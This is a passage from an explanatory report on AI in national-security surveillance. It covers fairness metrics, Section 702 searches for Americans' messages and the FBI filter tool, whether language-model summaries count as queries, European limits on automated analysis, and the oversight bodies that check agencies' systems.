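| Precision | 45% | 17% | 45% |

With the same false-positive rate, investigators waste far more of their time on group B. With the same precision, an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a flag. To match A on both measures, the program would have to find 162 real cases in group B, which has only 50. The general rule is:

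false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If a program has the same precision and false-positive rate in two groups with different base rates, its sensitivity must differ between them, so it misses a larger share of the real cases in one group. The only exception is a program that never raises a false alarm.

This dispute became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people. The company that made it replied, also correctly, that its higher-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups.

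The right choice depends on what officials do with a flag. If they put flagged people on a watchlist, the false-positive rate matters more, because each mistake harms an innocent person. If the flag only decides which file an analyst opens first, equal precision is easier to defend. But precision depends on base rates, and agencies usually know those only from their own records. In the example of the twelve teams, both groups had ten plotters, but the records showed eight in one group and four in the other. A program with equal precision on those records would reproduce the bias in them.

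### Whether software is easier to correct

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers about 5,000 invented CVs and counted the replies to measure discrimination. They found discrimination but had no way to change the employers' minds.

A program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care was much easier to examine. Mullainathan, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the program predicted the cost of treatment, and the health system spent less on Black patients. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent.

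This argument is strong when testers know the right answers. They know whose face is in each photograph, and a fluent speaker can judge a translation. The argument is much weaker for an agency with 20 known plotters, ten from each of two communities. If the program finds eight from one and six from the other, the difference could easily be chance.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses. When a program screens a whole population, nearly everyone screened is innocent, so the share of a group that the program flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate for that group. An agency could therefore compare these rates across groups without knowing who the plotters are. It would need some record of which group people belong to, though place of birth or home district might be enough.

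Someone must also be willing to act on the result. According to the Guardian, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face search program was biased, and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

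## Which laws govern machine searches of collected data

Most surveillance law dates from a time when searching someone's messages meant that a person read them. A program can now scan every message an agency holds and pass only a few to a person. Lawmakers and judges therefore have to decide whether the scan itself counts as a search. Their decision determines whether officials need approval before the program runs, when someone looks at the results, or not at all.

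### When only a machine reads the message

Suppose a program scans ten million people's messages for signs of a bomb plot, passes twelve people's messages to an analyst and keeps nothing from the rest. It is not obvious whether the program has invaded the other 9,999,988 people's privacy.

Richard Posner, then an American appeals court judge, argued in 2005 that a computer does not invade privacy by sifting through messages. He wrote that a computer isn't a sentient being, and that because it sifts the messages first, no officer ever reads most of them. Most legal scholars similarly think a computer cannot intrude on anyone until a person sees or acts on what it found, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review.

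One objection to the defence that no person reads the messages is that a machine can do harm on its own. The American court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance gave the example of an algorithm that puts someone on a no-fly list with no human involvement. Another is that people who know a program checks their messages for extremism may stop writing about religion or politics, even if no officer opens one. The philosopher Vincent Müller argued in 2009 that the defence fails in any case. Either people analyse what the program finds, or the machine understands the messages well enough to analyse them, and then its access is as objectionable as a person's. Such machines were hypothetical in 2009, but a language model that summarises a suspect's chats comes much closer to understanding them.

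The Texas note proposes a compromise test based on whether anything observable leaves the system. Labels and scores that stay inside a database harm nobody, but a listing, an alert or a summary counts, whether or not a person helped produce it. This test deals with the no-fly case and gives judges a rule they can apply. It does less to address self-censorship, or an agency that stores a score for all ten million people and later relaxes the rules on who may see them.

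Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has changed its position on whether a machine search interferes with the rights of people it does not flag. In 2008 it held that police do not interfere with a driver's rights when a camera reads a number plate, finds no match and immediately deletes the plate. In 2018 it held that they do, because they have deliberately checked every driver, including those they let pass.

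In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), Ardi Janjeva, Muffy Calder and Marion Oswald concluded that automated analysis can reduce intrusion by cutting the number of innocent people's messages that officers read, but can also add to it by revealing things that no officer could have worked out by hand. Their study, for Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews with people from government, law, universities and civil society. They suggested that officials weigh six factors: the data, the results, how far people inspect the material, the tool's design, how the agency manages the data, and the time and resources involved.

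On that approach, a program that looks for guns in one suspect's photographs is fairly unintrusive, while one that infers a million people's religion from their shopping is very intrusive, even if nobody reads the receipts. The study collected expert opinion and did not measure intrusion. Its factors also have no fixed weights, so two careful officials could disagree about the same tool.

### How Section 702 reaches Americans' messages

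The most important American law on searching collected messages is Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Each target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States and expects to have intelligence on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation or, since a 2024 amendment, drug trafficking.

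Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules, including those for choosing targets and searching their messages, but no judge approves individual targets. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts the number of targets in 2025 at about 350,000. It is a staff report, and the board, again short of members, did not vote on it.

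Suppose the NSA targets an Islamic State recruiter in Syria who exchanges messages with a student in Ohio. The agency gets both sides of the conversation, but not her messages to anyone else unless that person is also a target. She may be a recruit, a cousin or a student journalist. The law forbids officials from targeting the recruiter as a pretext for reading her messages, but they may keep what they collect and search it later. The NSA has always refused to estimate how many Americans' communications the programme holds, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

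An analyst who queries the raw messages must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design the query to avoid retrieving unrelated material. A US-person query uses a term reasonably likely to identify a particular American, such as Cole's name or email address. Agencies must record these terms but don't need a warrant to search for them.

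The FBI faces stricter rules because it also investigates crime at home. It can search only data connected to its full national security investigations. In 2025, that data came from about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600 people. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each US-person query in advance, and officials audit it twice afterwards.

### Its value and its misuse

The official evidence that Section 702 is useful is much better than it was for the NSA's old phone records programmes. PCLOB reports that Section 702 information appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. The information also contributed to the arrest of people planning to attack a concert in Europe, which a CIA fact sheet identifies as a 2024 Taylor Swift concert. The CIA director credited Section 702 with 70 per cent of his agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons.

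These figures come from the agencies that use the programme, and information can appear in a briefing article without being decisive. Still, Section 702 provides what foreign suspects wrote, so it makes sense that it would produce more than call records did.

Fewer public examples show the value of searching for Americans specifically. In 2023 the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack. It had first identified him less than a month earlier. PCLOB says several searches for his communications helped the bureau follow him when he changed messaging services. The government also uses some US-person queries to find and warn Americans whom foreign hackers have attacked.

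The surveillance court called the FBI's violations in these searches "persistent and widespread". Without good reason, agents searched for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a civil liberties institute at New York University. In 2024 Congress wrote the approval and audit rules into law.

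The FBI's US-person queries then fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, though ExecutiveGov calls the increase slight. The FBI also made 839 "sensitive" queries in 2025, up from 227, for terms connected with politicians, the media, religious groups and similar subjects. The figures don't show whether agents had good reasons for these queries.

PCLOB thinks the overall fall in searches shows that the rules deter unnecessary ones, and it reports that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's US-person queries from April to November 2024 complied with the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, highlights the board's concern that agents may now avoid proper searches too. Officials told the board about paperwork, tiring audits and fear of punishment for a mistake. The counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they are probably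 incomplete because a tool let agents run searches without recording them.

### The ruling on filter tools

In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that FBI staff were using a filter in the bureau's main surveillance database. In Cole's case, an agent could search for the recruiter without special approval and get thousands of messages, then pick Cole from a menu of people in contact with the recruiter and see only the messages between the two. The FBI did not count these selections, record reasons for them or require approval. The Justice Department decided that each selection ran a new query on the raw data instead of sorting results the agent already had, and the FBI turned the tool off in early 2025.

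PCLOB's staff think the privacy risk was minimal, because the filtered results would nearly always have appeared in the first search. That is a fair point about which messages the agent could reach, but an agent with 5,000 messages may never get to Cole's 40. The filter takes her straight to them, and the approval rule exists to control that step. The Brennan Center adds that nobody audited the filtered searches, so the 98.5 per cent figure excludes them.

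On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved Section 702's procedures for another year but objected to similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The opinion is secret. According to a New York Times report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, the judge held that narrowing the results for a foreign target to one American's messages turns the search into a US-person query, so the agencies would have to rebuild the tools to follow the stricter rules. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed those details itself. The administration said in its talking points only that the tools "could present deficiencies".

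In April, Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Justice Department was appealing the ruling. The government lost an earlier appeal of this kind. According to Lawfare, the appeals court for surveillance cases ruled that the FBI's 2018 procedures broke the law because they did not require a proper record of US-person search terms.

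The public knows little else about the opinion. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned against the programme, told colleagues in June that it described "serious abuses" and put the details in a classified letter (Wyden, 2026). The 2024 law requires officials to review important opinions for release within 180 days. They published the previous year's opinion after 178 days, but had not released this year's when the deadline passed in mid-September. The privacy group EPIC sued for the document on 24 November.

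### "Summarise everything relevant"

A filter menu is a crude way to find one person's messages in a large collection. An analyst could ask a language model to "summarise everything relevant" and get a paragraph about Cole without typing her name or choosing it from a menu.

The best public guidance comes from surveillance court decisions in 2023 and 2024, which the Texas note examines. In 2023 the court let the NSA treat "processing" as separate from a query. Processing covers steps in which a machine makes raw messages intelligible, or labels and organises them. A step no longer counts as processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the machine itself uses the information in an investigation. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages on arrival but returns them only in response to an analyst's query.

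An agency can therefore have a model index every message in advance, but a summary for an analyst is a query result and has to pass the three tests. A query for "everything relevant to the recruiter's travel plans" might pass, but one for "everything relevant" across the whole database should fail, because the analyst has no specific facts to support such a broad search and hasn't limited what it retrieves.

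Whether it is also a US-person query depends on how the model reaches Cole. The answers below apply the published definitions and the March ruling as reported. No court has published a decision on a language model's summary.

| How the analyst gets to Cole's messages | Is it a US-person query? |
|---|---|
| Types her name | Yes |
| Searches for the recruiter, then filters for Cole | Yes, according to reports of the March ruling |
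| Asks a model about "the student in Ohio he writes to" | Very probably, since the description identifies one American |
| Asks for a summary, and the model searches for Cole's name by itself | Probably, since the search term identifies her |
| Asks for a summary, and the model reads all the recruiter's messages and writes a paragraph on her | Unclear |

In the last case nothing has narrowed the search to Cole, so it looks like an ordinary search for a foreign target. Yet the analyst gets much the same information as she would with the filter, probably in a more convenient form. Just Security's article points out that because a model matches meaning, it can find people without anyone entering their names, and the usual record of search terms won't show that it did.

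A summary shouldn't count as a US-person query just because it mentions an American, since the analyst would then need approval before she knew whom it would mention. A better rule would consider what she asked for and what the model did to produce the summary. If she asks for a profile of each of the recruiter's contacts, she is seeking information about the Americans among them and should get approval first. If Cole turns up unexpectedly, the summary could call her "USP1", a kind of label agencies already use to hide Americans' names in reports. The analyst would then need approval to ask anything more about Cole.

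Agents make this harder because they choose their own search terms. The Texas note argues that current AI probably can't meet the requirement to give a factual reason before it sees the data, so a human analyst must start each query. A model can easily write a plausible reason, but a supervisor who receives 200 of them a day will be in the same position as the reviewer with 200 flags. Software could instead stop an agent whenever it tried to search for a name or number linked to an American, and ask the analyst to justify the search. This would miss searches by description, so the agency would also have to log every search and check samples.

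### Whether searching for an American needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Every appeals court to consider the question has allowed the government to collect Cole's side of the conversation without a warrant. Judges disagree about how the amendment applies when someone later searches the collected data for her.

The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a legal resident of Brooklyn whom agents arrested in 2011 as he set out to join militants in Pakistan. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that a search of stored messages could be a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back to the trial court. The appeals court compared the messages to a phone that police have lawfully seized but still need a warrant to search. In December 2024 the trial judge ruled, in a decision made public the next month, that such searches need a warrant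 unless an exception applies. Hers was the first court to reach that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. She nevertheless refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had acted in good faith. The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

The surveillance court rejects this approach. It judges the programme as a whole and finds it reasonable because of its rules on targets, searches and Americans' identities. The Texas note agrees, because a phone may hold a record of a person's entire life, while Section 702 data contains only her conversations with foreign targets. This argument is good for Cole, who has written to one target, but weaker for a reporter who has corresponded with thirty over five years, because a language model could combine those conversations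 into a detailed account of her sources and opinions.

Officials' main practical objection is that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that it would make collecting intelligence more difficult, if not impossible. Agents often search for a name because they don't yet have the probable cause that a warrant generally requires, which is why the searches are useful and why critics object to them. Congress could exempt emergencies and searches done with the person's consent, which would cover many victims of hacking, but a warrant rule would still prevent some early checks on suspects.

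After two short extensions, Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Collection continues because the surveillance court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the court could not approve another year of collection. Companies may resist before then, since two privately warned in 2024 that they would stop complying if the law lapsed.

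By late November 2026, supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said waiting would produce "a very different 702". Wyden and his allies want to wait because they expect the next Congress to be more willing to require warrants.

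### Data bought from brokers

An agency that needs a warrant to demand data may be able to buy the same data without one. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. Intelligence agencies interpret the ruling as covering data they force a company to hand over, not data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden this in 2021, and said it had given staff permission to search purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

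In a 2024 framework, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to identify sensitive commercial data and protect it more carefully. A later director can withdraw the framework because it is executive policy. The House passed a bill that year to stop the police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. About 50 House Democrats asked for such a ban again in April 2026. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), which argues against a quick renewal of Section 702, Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute said that renewing it without a ban on these purchases would be "incomprehensible".

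An FBI employee needs approval to search for Cole in the Section 702 database, but only "a rational reason" to look her up in a commercial tool such as Accurint. This difference makes some sense because her messages are more private than her driving licence. It is harder to justify for location data, since a phone that is at one address every night and at a mosque every Friday reveals its owner's home and probably her religion. Even if a broker has removed her name, anyone who knows the address can restore it.

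### Europe's limits on automated analysis

European courts are readier to treat a machine's analysis as an intrusion before anyone looks at the result. They mostly allow it, on conditions.

#### Passenger data

In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the directive on collecting airline passengers' data, which a Belgian human rights group had challenged, but narrowed it substantially. Officials must fix the criteria for suspicious passengers in advance, and may not use self-learning software that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. The court reasoned that neither the officer who checks a match nor a judge can properly examine it if nobody can tell why the program picked out that passenger.

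A random forest that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so the ban, read literally, might not cover it. The court's reasoning would still count against it, because the combined votes of several hundred trees don't give an officer a reason to assess. A short list of written criteria is easier to challenge, though it may well be less accurate.

The court also required clear standards for the officers who check each match by hand. Governments may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise must limit screening to particular routes or airports. After six months they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk, whereas the directive had allowed them to keep everyone's data for five years.

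#### Police databases in Germany

In 2023, Germany's constitutional court ruled on the use of software from the American company Palantir by police in Hesse to search and connect their separate databases. The police already held the data lawfully, but the court decided that linking it was a new intrusion because the software could produce knowledge about people that no single database contained. Police files also include witnesses, victims and people who report crimes, so a link analysis could draw in people not suspected of any crime as easily as suspects.

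Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found Hesse's law on automated police data analysis unconstitutional because it put almost no limit on the kinds of data or methods police could use. The court gave the state until the end of September 2023 to replace the law and struck down a similar one in Hamburg immediately. Under the ruling, lawmakers can let police analyse data broadly, but only to protect lives or other very important interests from an identifiable danger. Alternatively, they can tightly restrict the data and methods and allow analysis in more cases. The court warned that self-learning systems could make such analysis especially intrusive.

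#### France's algorithms

A 2015 French law lets the government require phone and internet companies to run algorithms on connection data, such as who contacted whom and when, to look for patterns that suggest a terrorist threat. The algorithms don't examine what people say. The first began running in 2017, and the searches continue today.

The French system has two stages. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an independent commission gives its opinion. The companies' data stay anonymous while the algorithm runs. If it finds a possible threat, the intelligence services need a second authorisation to identify the person. They must then delete the data within 60 days unless serious evidence confirms the threat.

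In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that this kind of analysis interferes with everybody's rights, whatever officials later do with the results. It allowed the analysis only during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, with review by a court or independent body. France made the power permanent in 2021 and strengthened the commission's role, and in 2024 it extended the algorithms to foreign interference on a trial basis. Anonymity protects people the algorithm does not flag, but it does not improve the low precision of searching a whole population.

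#### Bulk powers in Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows Britain's intelligence agencies to intercept communications in bulk, obtain communications data in bulk, hack equipment on a large scale, and keep bulk personal datasets. A minister issues each warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. Bulk interception must mainly target communications sent or received by people outside the British Islands, and analysts may select material only for purposes listed in the warrant.

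David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, studied about 60 cases for the government in 2016 and judged bulk interception vital. He also found that bulk communications data had been crucial in counterterrorism, while the American oversight board had concluded the opposite about the NSA's phone records. Most of his evidence was secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British programme worked better or he applied a lower standard than the board did.

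Britain already has something like the warrant rule that American reformers want. An analyst who wants to pick out and read the messages of someone in Britain from the bulk collection needs a targeted examination warrant, approved by a minister and a judicial commissioner. The rule applies whatever the person's nationality. It covers the content of messages but not the data about them, such as when they were sent and to whom. The commissioner reviews the minister's decision, whereas an American judge would decide alone. Even so, the British example weakens the claim that requiring prior approval for such searches would make intelligence work impossible.

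The European Court of Human Rights examined the older British system in 2021. It accepted bulk interception in principle, and found that collection itself affects people's rights and that the intrusion grows as officials select, read and keep the material. It ruled against Britain partly because no independent body had approved the warrants. The 2016 Act had already introduced independent approval.

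In 2024 Parliament amended the Act to let agencies keep datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as published text, under simpler approvals. Agencies had complained that the old rules made it hard to train machine-learning models on such material. The change also applies to data that people have made public about themselves, so whether social media posts qualify depends on how officials classify them.

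The Act still relies on the idea of selecting material for a person to examine, and its predecessor's protections applied when officials "read, looked at or listened to" messages. An officer who reads a model's summary of someone's messages has done none of these things to the messages themselves. If officials treated the summary as outside the rule, they could learn nearly everything in the messages without a warrant.

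## Who checks the agencies' systems

If officers treated a model's summary as outside the warrant rule, the people whose messages it covered would almost certainly never find out. Someone with access to the agency's files would have to notice, and that is the job of oversight bodies, meaning the courts, committees, commissioners and boards outside an agency that have the power to examine its work.

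Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls the problem facing overseers the "double black box", also the title of her 2025 book. The first box is the agency, whose secrecy keeps out voters, journalists and most judges. The second is the software, because an engineer can print out every number in a neural network and still not know why it gave John Harris a high score. An official can usually explain his own decision to a judge behind closed doors, but if he relied on a model, he may have only the score to offer.

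An overseer can find out how often a neural network is wrong without understanding how it works, just as an inspector can catch a faulty shop scale without taking it apart. But the overseer needs access to the agency to do this.

### What an overseer would need

An overseer needs a list of every system the agency uses, what it is for and when it last changed. She can't ask about a program she has never heard of, and the public heard of SKYNET only because of a leak. The agencies may not have a full list themselves. In comments to PCLOB, EPIC (2024) described an official report on the commercial data that American intelligence agencies buy. According to EPIC, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know how much data the agencies were buying, what kinds they bought or what they did with it.

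She also needs logs of what the system produced and what people did next. In the triage example, 48 per cent of the program's flags were right, so careful reviewers would reject about half of them. If the logs showed that they rejected 3 per cent, she would know they were barely checking the files they approved.

Error rates have to come from real cases, and a reviewer can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose she picks 400 people at random from the half a million flagged in the population search, and investigators find no plotter among them. If the investigators would have recognised a plotter, she can be 95 per cent sure that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of the flags are right. She could then challenge an agency that claims 10 per cent of them are right.

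An agency can easily make a demonstration impressive because it picks the example. Overseers therefore need the right to run their own tests, including on cases they expect the program to get wrong. They also need staff with security clearances who can write code and do statistics.

The table compares four bodies with this list. The last is Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose judges approve surveillance warrants and whose inspectors visit the agencies.

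| Body | Systems it knows about | Logs and error rates | Tests of its own | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Those the government describes to it | Government audits of whether searches followed the rules | None | Can appoint outside experts |
| US intelligence committees | Those that agencies report or members ask about | On request | None | A few staff |
| PCLOB | Those in the counterterrorism programmes it reviews | On request | Watches agencies' demonstrations | Small staff |
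| IPCO | Those used under surveillance powers | Inspectors read records and look for breaches of the law | Can demand access to systems | A panel of scientists |

None of the four oversight bodies routinely publishes how often an agency's AI is wrong. The audits they see mostly concern whether an officer was allowed to run a search, so a lawful search would pass even if it merged the records of two men called John Harris.

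### The surveillance court and the committees

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has the strongest power of the American oversight bodies, because it can refuse to approve the rules for Section 702. Its decisions on the NSA's processing and the CIA's search tool also show that judges can deal with software. But it mostly learns about problems from the government. Officials discovered the FBI's use of the filter tool in August 2024, and the court ruled on similar tools 19 months later. EPIC notes that the court has reprimanded agencies for failing to tell it about breaches.

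The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has authority only over surveillance under the 1978 Act. Its judges do not review face searches with Clearview AI, Accurint reports or scores that help to put people on the watchlist.

The House and Senate intelligence committees cover much more. The law requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", and the committees can issue subpoenas and cut budgets, so they could demand an inventory of the agencies' systems and their error rates at any time. But members have little time for technical detail and can't tell the public what they learn in secret. Senator Wyden, for example, had to put his account of the March 2026 ruling in a classified letter. The House committee is also one of the main advocates of faster AI adoption by the agencies. It can still be a tough critic, but it may be slow to find fault with tools it has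 asked for.

Congress can make requests to the agencies binding through the annual intelligence authorisation act, which sets policy for them and often requires them to report on particular subjects. It could now use the House's draft of the 2027 act to require a classified inventory or to give an outside body the right to run tests.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the only American body whose main task is to weigh counterterrorism against privacy. The Senate confirms its five members, who come from both parties. The board can see classified records but can't order an agency to change anything, so its influence depends on its reports. Its 2014 report on the phone records programme, for example, gave Congress evidence that the programme had achieved very little.

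On 11 July 2024 the board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism. Speakers included Miranda Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. In written comments, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute said that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly disclosed specifics of how the agencies used AI against terrorism.

EPIC sent the board a long list of questions to put to the agencies, and several of them match what an overseer would need:

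- Is there a list of every AI system in use?
- Who tests the systems, and is the tester independent, technically qualified and cleared?
- How often do reviewers overrule the machine?
- Do logs exist, and how often do supervisors read them?
- Can anybody establish afterwards whether AI played a part in a decision, and who is liable if it was wrong?

Some of EPIC's demands went further. It wanted an explicit ban on AI making decisions without human intervention, and it thought agencies should not use face recognition for surveillance at all. It presented the benefits of AI as unproven, which was fair on the public evidence in 2024. Some of its technical arguments have held up less well, such as its description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that only predict common phrases, but its questions don't depend on that description.

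The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had published no review of the agencies' AI when it lost the power to act on the subject in January 2025. That month President Trump fired its three Democratic members, including its most technical member, the computer scientist Edward Felten. Only one Republican, Beth Williams, remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, as EPIC (2025) noted when it and other groups asked Congress to step in.

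Felten and Travis LeBlanc sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order that would have reinstated them. It reasoned that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields a president's appointees from his control, because voters can hold only the president to account. The two men argued that the board could not do its legal duties without a quorum, but the judges replied that the Supreme Court had sided with the government despite similar arguments about another agency.

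The appeal then waited for a decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). Felten and LeBlanc's best remaining argument is probably that their board only investigates and advises, while the trade commission enforces the law. Their case was still open in mid-November, when James (2026) supported them in the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

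Williams insisted in 2025 that the board was "open for business", pointing out that its staff had kept working through several earlier periods without a quorum, most recently in 2021 and 2022. PCLOB staff have since finished their review of Section 702, before Congress's April 2026 deadline, and given Congress a classified version. But board members now know that a president can dismiss them for a report he dislikes.

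The board's review of the FBI's open source tools shows that it has problems besides the loss of its quorum. The board approved the project in January 2017, but PCLOB did not publish the result, a staff report, until November 2025. The staff were still sending the bureau questions that autumn. Seven weeks before the report came out, the FBI stopped using three Thomson Reuters products, including a licence plate reader. The board had also limited the project to the FBI in 2017, so the staff could not examine what other intelligence agencies buy from data brokers and could only suggest that someone else do it.

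A review that takes nearly nine years is too slow to check software that changes every few months, though it can describe an agency's policies. FBI staff demonstrated the three riskiest tools to the reviewers several times, but the published version of the review contains no test results for those tools.

### Rules the executive sets for itself

Most American rules on AI in national security come from the White House and the agencies themselves. The most detailed are in a framework that the Biden administration published in October 2024. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It labelled others "high-impact", including classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist where that could affect their liberty or entry to the country.

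For high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system in realistic conditions, have it checked by someone who had not built it, train its operators to resist automation bias and list it in a yearly inventory. These requirements covered most of what an overseer would need, but senior officials could waive the requirements, and the inventories stayed inside the executive branch.

A president can also change such rules without asking Congress, and no court or committee could have enforced the framework against Trump. In January 2025 he revoked the executive order behind it and told officials to revise or rescind anything done under the order that held back American leadership in AI.

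A 2025 memorandum requires most federal agencies to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI but exempts the intelligence agencies. The privacy board, PCLOB, complies with the memorandum, and its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the board uses no AI of the kinds covered and does not expect to. The public therefore knows more about the board's use of AI than about its use by the intelligence agencies the board oversees.

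### Britain's four stages

IPCO has two advantages over PCLOB. Its judges approve warrants before surveillance starts, and the Investigatory Powers Act obliges officials to give the commissioner access to their systems. But IPCO still depends heavily on what agencies tell it. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for complaints against the agencies, ruled that MI5 had held some people's data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019. MI5 did not tell the commissioner about the problem until 2019, and in the meantime judges approved warrants on the understanding that MI5's safeguards worked.

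IPCO also has a Technology Advisory Panel (TAP) of scientists and engineers. The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) sets out questions about an AI model at four stages of its life. The table applies a selection of them to the invented classifier that scored people.

| Stage | Some of the questions | Applied to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Why is the past a good guide to future behaviour? Why wouldn't simple rules do? | Engineers would have to defend learning from a few plotters, all different |
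| Development | What biases do the data contain, and who vouches for where they came from? | They would have to explain how they chose the "innocent" cases |
| Operation | Do results arrive too fast for people to inspect? Can staff stop partway? | Half a million flags would fail the first question |
| Exploitation | Do the results feed another model without a person in between? How do staff report harm? | A flag could enter a database that trains the next version |

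The question about feeding results into another model addresses the problem in the example of the twelve teams, who used each year's findings to decide where to look next. A less obvious question from the panel, about the concept stage, is whether more intrusion during training could mean less when the system is used.

If engineers could halve the classifier's false-positive rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, by reading the files of another 5,000 innocent people, this would spare about 250,000 people a false flag in the search of 50 million, which looks worthwhile. It would spare only about 200 a year among the 40,000 people whom somebody had already referred, and it is much less clear that this would justify reading the extra files. A flat rule against using more personal data in training would treat both cases the same way.

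The aid has 26 questions over the four stages and nine more for an overall judgement, but no right answers and no pass mark. The panel says it is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality, which is whether an intrusion is justified by its purpose. An agency can therefore ignore it. It may be most useful to judges as a source of questions to ask when deciding whether to approve a warrant. If Parliament made written answers a condition of the warrant, inspectors could later compare them with what happened.

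In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that Britain's agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. It wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. In a companion article, it said AI tools may change surveillance as much as the public's move to the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s.

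Privacy International acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its account of the law is stronger than its account of what the agencies do. An agency exempt from one law is still supervised, since IPCO approves its warrants and inspects its records. IPCO checks whether officers were entitled to read the material they obtained, but no outside body clearly has the duty to check whether a model summarised it correctly.

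Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has similar worries about AI in general. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as patchy and noted that many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates their work. It also found that people often don't know that AI has affected them. That makes it hard to seek a remedy, and harder still if the decision is secret.

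In a 2025 survey for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing even very sensitive data, such as medical records that identify the patient. Most said they knew little about what these agencies do. As in the Finnish survey on passenger screening, respondents were judging scenarios and had no way to know how often the real tools make mistakes.

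### AI laws that leave out national security

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and several governments, including France, pressed for a clear exclusion.

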